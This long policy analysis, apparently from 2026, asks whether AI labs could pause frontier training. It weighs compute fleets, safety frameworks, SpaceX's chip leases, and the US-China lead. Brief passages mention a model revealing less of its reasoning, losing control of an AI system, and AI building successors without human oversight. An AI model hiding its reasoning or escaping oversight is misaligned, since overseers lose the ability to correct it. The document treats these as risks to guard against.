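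Google also considers competitors when deciding whether to release a model. If another company already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little danger. Anthropic's policy allows similar reasoning but still requires a delay in a few cases. Google's framework has no such requirement, so DeepMind wouldn't have to slow down even if it had a large lead.

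It is also unclear who could order a stop. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of GovAI praises new thresholds that require Google to act before a risk becomes severe, but finds the governance section thin because Google doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. Google may consult outside experts when it sees a need, and it aims to tell governments about serious risks it hasn't contained, but neither step gives outsiders a way to verify a pause.

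### Hassabis's case for slowing down together

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has consistently treated slowing down as a task for the whole industry. Semafor reported that in February 2026 he and Dario Amodei both suggested that no single AI company could slow development without regulators' involvement. In July he proposed an American-led standards body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees US stockbrokers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary.

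When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours, as Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Google has since been planning a standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic.

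Other senior people at DeepMind want precautions but haven't called for a halt. Shane Legg, another co-founder, warned that capabilities must not get ahead of safety and called Amodei's idea worth considering, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). The same article describes an essay by DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who worried that OpenAI's Astra revealed less of its reasoning than earlier models. They thought regulation could help, but that developers could also keep building more capable models if they designed them to stay transparent.

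DeepMind's releases that autumn show no sign of a slowdown. On September 30, Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a limited group because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Four weeks later it launched Gemini 4 Carbon, which Pichai said was better than Argon in almost every area. Carbon was also limited to selected users at first. Gemini 4 Neon followed on November 18. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted it as the fourth model in seven weeks.

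Releasing models in quick succession doesn't prove that DeepMind trained them equally quickly, since it had presumably done much of the work earlier. But restricting Argon only limited who could use that model, and Google still launched a better one within a month. DeepMind may have delayed some training privately, but if so, it passed up a chance to show its competitors that it was willing to slow down.

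In August, Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concern that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. The move puts the team further from the people who decide what to train, though it doesn't prove that Google cares less about safety.

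### Why DeepMind hasn't paused

DeepMind is in third place, which gives it a respectable reason not to pause alone. If it paused while Anthropic and OpenAI stayed almost level with each other, they would have the same reasons to hurry as before, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model when a team further back drops out. DeepMind would fall further behind, and Google might end up renting its chips to one of them. Hassabis's preference for joint action makes sense in that position.

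That argument wouldn't apply if DeepMind took a clear lead, and Google is spending heavily to get one. To speed up DeepMind's research, Google gives it priority over cloud customers and loses short-term revenue. A pause would also cost Google revenue, but since it already accepts such losses for DeepMind, a shortage of money is unlikely to be what has kept it from pausing.

Pichai is also responsible for search, cloud services and Alphabet's share price, whereas Anthropic's founders control enough votes to protect a delay from impatient shareholders. After the third-quarter results, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading, a loss of over $280 billion in market value. Investors were reacting to slow growth in search and heavy spending, and they might welcome a pause that saved cash. But an executive who feared a similar reaction to a pause would worry much more about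 the share price than about the cost of idle chips, because the fall was about 140 times the $2 billion it would cost to leave a million research chips idle for six weeks.

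## Meta and SpaceXAI, well-funded developers behind the leaders

Google DeepMind can argue that pausing alone would achieve little while Anthropic and OpenAI carry on. Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI can make the same argument more strongly. They had the fourth- and fifth-largest compute fleets in December 2025, and both are still trying to catch up in capability. Their decisions matter most if the leaders stop. Each developer belongs to a parent company with other large businesses, so neither needs revenue from its next model to cover its costs.

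### What a follower's pause changes

If SpaceXAI stops training for two months while the leaders continue, the best models still arrive on the same dates, and SpaceXAI falls two months further behind. Its pause does little for safety beyond removing whatever risk its own models would have added.

The effect is different once the leaders have stopped. Suppose Meta is six months behind them in capability and SpaceXAI is ten months behind. Assuming equal labor and the compute gaps of December 2025, the formula Tadepalli used implies that Meta would work at about 78% of OpenAI's pace and SpaceXAI at about 63%. If OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stopped, Meta would reach their level in about eight months. If Meta stopped too, SpaceXAI would need about 16 months. Meta joining would therefore give the leaders about eight more months before another developer caught up, not counting Chinese developers.

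The six and ten months are invented figures, and the real times could be shorter because followers can learn from models the leaders have released. But a follower that keeps going limits how long the leaders can wait. Its pause would also help everyone else most when it has the most to lose by pausing, since Meta would be giving up its chance to take first place.

A follower can therefore support a slowdown by the leaders without giving up much, and can even gain from it. Its support is better evidence of its intentions if it also promises to stop before it overtakes them.

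### How SpaceXAI became a landlord

SpaceXAI began as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. It built data centers very quickly. Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* reports that xAI built its first Colossus center, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days and doubled it in another 92. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI.

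SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued the combined business at about $1.25 trillion, as aicounsel (2026), in *EVERYTHING IS COMPUTE" (WOWZER ANTHROPIC + XAI TIE UP)*, recounts. In May, Musk announced that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company and put its products under the SpaceXAI name, Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026) reports. The same week, SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. More tenants followed:

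| Tenant | What it rents | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 325,000 chips under the June terms, with more since | $1.25 billion at first, about $3.1 billion from December |
| Google | 110,000 chips | $920 million |
| Reflection, a startup that builds open-source models | Newer Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 | $150 million |

The Google figures come from The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*, and the Reflection figure from Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). At full delivery, the three contracts would bring SpaceX about $50 billion a year. The first Anthropic and Google deals, together worth $26 billion a year, exceeded SpaceX's 2025 revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

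In posts quoted by Willison, Musk said he was comfortable renting out Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that SpaceX also had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Colossus 1's chips counted in full toward SpaceX's total H100-equivalents, but they were less useful to SpaceXAI than that total suggested.

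The 110,000 chips that Google rents from SpaceX equal about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Google pays roughly $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, more than twice the rate for a typical three-year contract in early 2026. At that price, SpaceX gives up about $330 million a month in rent for every 100,000 H100-equivalents it keeps for Grok. Anthropic and Google can pay so much because customers want their models. To justify keeping the chips, SpaceXAI would have to earn as much from them with a less popular model, or believe that they would help it catch up.

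A developer can own a lot of compute and still fall behind, and its chips then tend to go to the leaders through the market. If Anthropic's capacity has grown in line with its payments, the number of chips it rents will have risen from 325,000 at first to about 800,000 in December 2026, each at least as fast as an H100. SpaceXAI itself used only 615,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025.

### Whether SpaceX could slow its tenants

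When Musk announced the Anthropic deal, he wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Such a condition could let the owner of a data center stop a dangerous training run. However, it wasn't in the press release, and it was unclear whether the contract contained it (Fortune, 2026). Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm.

The ordinary exit clause is better documented, but it is slow. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. Under the June terms, either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. The terms Anthropic disclosed in October allow no notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so SpaceX couldn't use this clause to take back any chips before early April 2027. Anthropic would also pay more to leave, about $9 billion during a 90-day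 notice period, up from $3.7 billion.

Even then, SpaceX couldn't stop Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic has 4 million H100-equivalents and loses the 800,000 or so it rents from SpaceX. If its research compute falls in proportion, the formula Tadepalli used implies that Anthropic's software progress would slow by a little under 10%. The field might not slow, since SpaceX could train Grok on the chips or rent them to someone else. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers.

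SpaceX would also struggle to leave the chips idle. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided about $5.0 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while the company's operating profit was only $2.79 billion. In July, Musk called Anthropic the leader in AI and said he would never cut it off in a way that "hurt them badly", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).

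Musk has a competitive reason to keep the option of reclaiming the chips. A short lease would let SpaceX take compute back if it needed more for Grok, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. A tenant couldn't easily tell whether a competing landlord had taken chips back for safety or to get ahead.

### Musk's support for pacing

In July 2026, Musk proposed that rival AI companies review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The proposal applied to releases, so a developer could follow it and still train at full speed.

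Musk went further on September 12. An hour after Dario Amodei published his call to pace the frontier, Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz calls this a surprise because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk had, however, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month.

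That history is a reason for caution about the September post, which named no training run that SpaceXAI would delay and no date. Karpf trusts Amodei's sincerity but not Musk's. Musk would also benefit if the leaders slowed down, because his company is behind them. But SpaceX rents compute to other developers, and customers that train less may eventually rent less. Anthropic alone accounted for about two-thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter.

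SpaceX's rental business kept growing after the post. Google began receiving capacity under its contract in October, and Anthropic disclosed the enlarged agreements in a filing that month. In late November, Musk said Google wanted still more, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). Google has described the rented chips as a stopgap to meet demand for Gemini from business customers, but renting them may free Google's own chips for research. These deals give more compute to two of the three most capable developers. If that affects the pace of frontier development, it speeds it up.

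The company is also still building quickly. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) shows that its AI division's capital spending was more than twice its revenue in the third quarter. Most of that quarter came before Musk's post, so the spending doesn't contradict it. But analysts expect SpaceX's total capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

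### Meta's money and its rule for stopping

Meta can fund its AI lab with advertising revenue. It made an operating profit of about $83 billion in 2025 and spent $72 billion on data centers and other capital projects. Fortune reported in October that Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026. The Next Web reported the same month that construction had pushed Meta's free cash flow below zero. The cash shortage comes from expansion, as it does at Alphabet.

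If Meta used half of its roughly one million H100-equivalents for research, and similar chips rented for $2 an hour, six weeks of computing time on the research chips would be worth about $1 billion, or 1.2% of Meta's 2025 operating profit. Leaving those chips idle for six weeks would forgo that amount.

If Meta's lab paused, the company's recommendation and advertising systems could use the freed chips. Meta credits AI with recent growth in its advertising, so a pause could help the business that funds the lab. Meta also had no cloud division through which to rent out the chips when Epoch AI compiled its data on chip owners in early 2026. A pause would therefore keep them away from other frontier developers, which makes it better for slowing the field than a pause by Google or SpaceX, because those companies could rent their chips to a leader.

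Meta first set out when it would stop developing a model in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons:

| Risk level | What the model can do | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| High | Give significant help toward a catastrophic attack, without making one possible | Withholds release and works on safeguards |
| Critical | Uniquely make such an attack possible, with no adequate safeguard | Stops development and limits access to a few experts |

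Unlike Google DeepMind's framework, which requires only better security for further development, Meta's 2025 framework promised to stop work on a model because of what it could do. But the promise covered only models that would "uniquely" enable an attack. If Anthropic already sells a model that can help with the same attack, Meta's model may not make anything newly possible, so Meta could continue. The rule is most likely to stop Meta if it takes the lead. The 2025 framework also had no threshold for models that automate AI research, the danger that most worries supporters of pacing.

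On July 28, 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a reason not to slow down. He argued that making "personal superintelligence" widely available would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Employees of frontier developers published their petition for a way to slow the field the same day, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Zuckerberg's argument supports spreading access to AI, but it doesn't show that the next model has to arrive soon, because Meta could share existing models widely while delaying stronger ones. He wasn't among the four executives whom Berkowitz lists as endorsing a slower pace in September.

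### Delays with other causes

Both companies have had delays that outsiders could mistake for restraint. In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. A developer gives up much less by holding back a disappointing model than by holding back a good one.

SpaceXAI's Grok 5 was late as well. Musk had said in late 2025 that it would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still in training in May, according to a passage from SpaceX's share prospectus that Willison quotes. In March, Musk had written that he was rebuilding xAI from the foundations because the company hadn't got it right the first time. The rebuilding plausibly caused some of the delay, and it had nothing to do with the model being dangerous.

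SpaceXAI's data centers have also caused interruptions. In September, the company apologized for an outage that affected Grok and its "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). The accident may have slowed SpaceX's tenants more abruptly than its contracts would let it slow them deliberately. The power supply is also vulnerable to disruption. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes dozens of temporary gas turbines at the site and fights over permits and pollution. If regulators shut down some of the turbines, training might slow, though their aim would be to protect local air quality.

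These delays don't show whether either company would hold back a finished model it considered dangerous. The strongest evidence of restraint from Meta is a written promise that applies only above a very high threshold, and from SpaceXAI it is a statement of support from its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by stopping work they said they would otherwise have done.

### What each would lose

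SpaceX might make money from a short pause at SpaceXAI by renting out its research chips. After the first Anthropic and Google rentals, it had roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents left from its mid-2026 fleet. If half of those were doing research, renting them out for six weeks at Google's price would bring in about $1.8 billion. Tenants probably wouldn't pay that much for such a short lease, and the chips might go to a leading developer. But SpaceXAI's own products bring in relatively little. Without Anthropic's payments and about $450 million from Reflection, the AI division's third-quarter revenue comes to roughly $2.1 billion, including revenue from the social network X.

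A pause by the whole field could hurt SpaceX much more. Analysts expect its debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, and its largest AI customer can give notice from early 2027. If Anthropic stopped training for a year and rented fewer chips, SpaceX could lose up to $37 billion in annual revenue while still paying for new data centers.

Meta has no such rental income to protect. It is spending up to $145 billion a year to catch up with the leading developers, and a slowdown would mainly delay that effort. Meta might also have to postpone training the models that some of its new data centers were meant to train.

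## Whether the American lead over China leaves time to slow down

If every leading American developer stopped training, including Meta and SpaceXAI, Chinese developers would probably be the next to reach the frontier. Their models seem to be about six months behind. They also have far less compute, so without new American models to learn from, they might need a year or more to catch up. That would be enough time for all the American developers to repeat the pauses of 2026 together, but the AI Futures Project thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years.

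### What Chinese developers can buy

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world total, so Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million, less than the 1.74 million that OpenAI alone used.

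The real gap is somewhat smaller, because the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but doubts that smuggling could bring China close to parity. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. Adding about 500,000 uncounted H100-equivalents to the Chinese figure would be enough to lower the ratio from 14 to 1 to that level.

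China's largest sites are also much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. A developer can spread a training run over several sites, but SpaceX's trouble with Colossus 1 suggests that connecting sites is hard.

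The gap in spending is narrower. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese companies will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, compared with about $800 billion in the United States. If a dollar bought the same compute in both countries, the American advantage would move toward 6 to 1. But Chinese companies can't get all the chips they want, and money is getting tighter too. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

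China's AI developers also earn much less than their American rivals. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports Rhodium's estimates of annualized revenue, which range from $4 billion for ByteDance to $500 million for DeepSeek. The six leading companies' revenues total about $10.5 billion, a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Anthropic spent nearly $10.5 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

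One reason is that Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can sell access to them. Competitors were offering Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash within hours of its release in August. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, as 张 reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an account of Epoch AI's research. Only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. A better model therefore brings a Chinese developer much less money for its next chips than it brings Anthropic.

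Low revenue constrains startups such as Z.ai and Moonshot more than it does ByteDance and Alibaba, which can draw on other businesses. DeepSeek partly makes up for its small supply of compute by using more than 70% of it for training.

### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best model on its cybersecurity index among open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

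The index covers only one field, and the gap could differ in others. The latest estimate for general capability, Parrack's from October, gives only an American lead of "a few months" in AI research and development. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put Chinese companies about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. That figure is old by the standards of 2026, and it was one executive's judgment.

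These estimates agree fairly well, but they mostly reflect publicly available models. American developers often keep their best models internal for months, so their real lead may be longer. It could also disappear suddenly if someone stole the weights of an unreleased model.

### Why ten times the compute gives a lead of months

The formula used earlier for the American companies puts a rival with a tenth of the compute about 20 months behind if its fleet quadruples every year. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar figure of one to two years. The gap between American and Chinese models appears to be only about a third as long, probably because a follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work.

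Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. A follower that knows the new methods can therefore match last year's best model more cheaply than the leader built it. Followers often know these methods because researchers publish many of them, and Alexander thinks each country quickly adopts or steals most of the other's advances. When DeepSeek surprised investors with cheap, capable models in January 2025, Dario Amodei argued that its savings fitted the existing trend of falling costs, according to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*.

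A follower can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. The follower sends the stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The leader may have needed a great deal of reinforcement learning to get those answers, while the follower pays only for the queries and the extra training.

Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, and that the follower learns them immediately. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be this far behind:

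| What the follower can use | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Its own growing fleet | 20 |
| The fleet and better methods | 11 |
| Also distillation that halves the compute it needs | 8 |
| Also distillation that cuts the compute it needs by two-thirds | 6 |

The efficiency gain and the savings from distillation are made-up round numbers, but they show that a tenfold gap in chips is compatible with a six-month gap in models. If Chinese compute only doubled each year, the first row would be 40 months, and copying would have to explain even more of the difference.

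Distillation's contribution to China's progress is disputed. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were using it without permission to close the gap quickly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). Anthropic and the US government both have reasons to blame copying, while Chinese developers have reasons to play it down.

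### What ordinary safety rules would cost

Alexander set out to answer the complaint that safety regulation would hand the race to China. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, which would mostly make large developers publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities, report what they find and protect whistleblowers. His calculation goes like this:

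- METR and a similar nonprofit, Apollo Research, have budgets that he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work itself.
- He expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add about a thousandth.
- People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%.
- Later rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1%.
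- If training costs 2% more, a tenfold American advantage becomes 9.8-fold.

The last step is right, and the difference equals about five days by the months formula, but the training cost looks far too high. If research takes half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026, and the final run takes a tenth to a quarter of research spending, the run costs $2.5 billion to $6.3 billion. With the same allowance for staff and delay, the tests would add 4 to 10% to that.

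Alexander's conclusion still holds because a developer's speed depends on all its research, not just final runs. $25 million is again a thousandth of $25 billion in research compute, and his allowance for staff and delay brings the figure back to 1%. Even a 10% cost, roughly what OpenAI's monitoring might add to its research, would reduce the American lead by only about 25 days.

He also considers the possibility that his estimate is too low by a factor of ten and that there are ten such measures. If each measure reduced a tenfold advantage by 10%, the ten together would bring it below fourfold and shorten the lead by about eight months. He accepts that losses on that scale could change the outcome of a close race.

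The calculation treats safety as an added expense, so it doesn't cover a full pause. A developer with a large fleet of chips can easily spend 2% more on each model and keep training. If all American developers stopped for a year, Chinese developers would have a year to catch up, regardless of the cost of leaving American chips idle. Alexander discusses pauses only briefly, and only those that China joins, because most people who want a pause are asking for a treaty.

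Delay is also the weakest part of his 1% figure. If a regulator took two months to approve each model, the developer would wait two months whether it had a million chips or ten million. It could use the time for other research, as Anthropic did in November, if the rule allowed it.

### Bessent's case against pausing

In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported the remarks the same week that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about the speed of development.

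Even if China never pauses, a country that is six months ahead can pause for six weeks and still be ahead. Bessent's premise therefore allows a pause, as long as it is shorter than the lead. But he has a good reason to keep any pause well under six months, because nobody knows the lead precisely. If it were three months, a four-month pause would put China ahead.

His claim that nothing else matters is harder to defend. Losing control of an American system would matter too, and a longer lead doesn't prevent that unless developers use the time. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But it asks what China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, since a country with a better benchmark score still has to build drones and train people to use them.

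Bauschard also points out that a very long American lead could be dangerous. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects if they thought US companies were close to AGI. Extending the lead could then provoke the conflict it was meant to deter.

### One company or all of them

Bessent's argument is a weak objection to one company pausing alone. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be ahead of China. Suppose Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. A pause of any length could then shorten the American lead by at most two months. If Anthropic were level with OpenAI, the pause would barely affect the lead.

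But a company that pauses alone can't rely on the American lead over China to protect its position, because other American developers would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. A company that cites China as its reason for not pausing may really be worried about its American competitors.

If all American developers stop together, they keep their places relative to one another, and the lead over China starts to shrink:

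| | One company stops | All American developers stop |
|---|---|---|
| Who catches up first | Another American developer, within weeks or months | Probably a Chinese developer, after 6 to 17 months |
| Effect on the American lead | Little or none | Shrinks for as long as the pause lasts |
| Effect on when dangerous AI arrives | Little, as others continue | Could be months |

The six-month figure applies if Chinese developers keep making progress as fast as American developers do now. The 17-month figure comes from the formula Tadepalli used, in which a country with a tenth of the compute and equal labor progresses about 35% as fast. The AI Futures Project's earlier estimate of about a year falls between the two.

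The formula also implies that Chinese developers should be falling steadily further behind. But the estimates from January and October are both around six months, which suggests that learning from American models has been making up the difference. After a pause began, Chinese developers could keep learning from the models already on sale for a while, but they would have to do the research for the next step themselves.

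*America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that if open models elsewhere depend on American advances, a slowdown by American developers would also slow progress on those models, particularly if the Americans released new capabilities more slowly than they developed them. The essay calls this speculation. An awkward consequence is that American developers would keep their lead most securely by continuing dangerous research in private.

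### Slowing research without stopping it

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow AI development without losing its lead because its compute advantage puts it years ahead. He suggests, for example, capping the compute that developers use for research while they continue using existing AI. He expects that as AI improves, extra compute will provide more AI researchers, more experiments, and more AI workers for the economy and the military.

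A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the United States has nine times China's compute, both countries use the same share of their compute for research, and American developers cut their research compute to a fifth. They would still have 1.8 times as much research compute as Chinese developers. By Tadepalli's formula, American progress would slow by about half but still be 30% faster than Chinese progress.

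If the cap lasted two years, American developers would do a little less than one year's work at their old pace, which would delay dangerous capabilities by about a year. Chinese developers would do about nine months' work, so they would end up slightly further behind than they started if they had no American models to copy. Copying would leave them closer, but they would still have to do their own research to take the lead.

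Alexander thinks China has accepted being a year or two behind on models and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones faster than the United States. Slowing American research would do little to help that plan, as long as American companies and the military kept adopting existing models.

The calculation treats each country as a single developer, which overstates the American lead. American compute is divided among competitors that repeat much of one another's work. If China pooled its chips and the United States didn't, the Chinese project would have about 1 million H100-equivalents, 60% as many as OpenAI had in December 2025. In that case, if OpenAI cut its research to a fifth, it would be much slower than the Chinese project.

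Parrack considers this objection, along with the risk that export controls fail or the United States accidentally loses its lead. Pooling seems unlikely to happen soon. Rhodium Group expects even a more aggressive Chinese state to invest in chips rather than frontier developers. But a cap based on today's ratio would need to be loose enough, or easy enough to lift, for American developers to respond if China changed course.

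### Export controls as a source of time

Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous but draws a different conclusion. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment. He also said that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over China (quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz, 2026). If the lead is only six months, developers can't safely stop for a year, so gaining the time he wants would require either a gradual slowdown or a longer lead.

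Amodei hopes to lengthen the American lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and by cracking down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wants action against unauthorized distillation and better security at AI companies. In testimony to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) had said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

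Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and about twice as much if Nvidia could sell China a strong enough chip. If the two countries' total compute eventually reached those ratios, the hardware lead would be about 30, 20 or 6 months, respectively. The best and worst cases differ by two years, whereas the safety rules Alexander considered would cause a delay of about five days.

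He sometimes writes as if the 31-fold figure described the existing fleets, but one year of additions wouldn't change the total that much. Export controls have to last several years to have their full effect, and they have recently loosened. Rhodium reports that shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China began in August 2026. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, measured by the chips' rated speed, so controls on finished chips alone will probably matter less over time. Alexander expects China's chip shortage to last until the 2030s.

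Stopping distillation might help sooner. In the table of lags, distillation that saves two-thirds of the compute shortens the gap by about five months, while doubling the American compute advantage would lengthen it by only about three. A developer can limit distillation by watching for suspicious accounts or by releasing its best models late, although a late release costs it revenue.

Amodei's critics object that he wants China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Shultz calls distillation more a commercial problem than a security threat. Outsiders should discount Anthropic's claims about how much damage distillation does because the company has a commercial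 interest in the issue, though that interest doesn't make the compute argument wrong.

Shultz also objects that Amodei gave no evidence that Chinese developers would take risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". A longer American lead makes the world safer only if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, and after the summer's break-ins, it is hard to claim that the whole American industry has been careful.

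### When safety needs years

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that the American lead is "nowhere near" long enough for the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary. He doesn't expect developers to become confident within a year or two that they can align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping on the research. If he's right, Amodei's plan would fail for lack of time, even if it had no other problems. The lead could last longer under a gradual slowdown than under a full stop, but an advantage in compute wouldn't keep China behind indefinitely.

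A lead of six to 17 months could still leave time to fix security or study a worrying model. It could also allow a moderate speed limit, such as keeping each new model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this limit would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A six-month lead could be long enough for that, with little time to spare.

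Lifland hopes that an early pause would show China that the United States is serious and provide time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, he would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. Amodei's plan also involves slowing China down, and in both plans the measures that keep China behind may also make it less willing to agree to a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would accept any deal that left it permanently in second place.

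## Proposals for developers to slow down together

American developers that slowed down together would lose some of their lead over China but keep their positions relative to one another, so a developer wouldn't need a lead over the others to join. Even two companies that were level could stop together, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind.

Each developer would still need cash to cover its compute bills while its next model was delayed. It would lose less revenue than if it paused alone, because customers couldn't switch to a rival's newer model. But OpenAI would run out of money long before Alphabet.

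Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the usual obstacle, which is that everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but any developer that does so alone risks losing the race. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by racing even when it knows its rival will slow down, so the two need someone to enforce their agreement. Cooperation is easier in the intermediate case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, because each firm is willing to slow down if the other does, and mainly needs good evidence that the other will. Which problem developers face depends partly on how dangerous their executives think racing is, and a single executive who thinks the danger is small could keep everyone racing.

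### From a request for tools to specific limits

Axios reports that on June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

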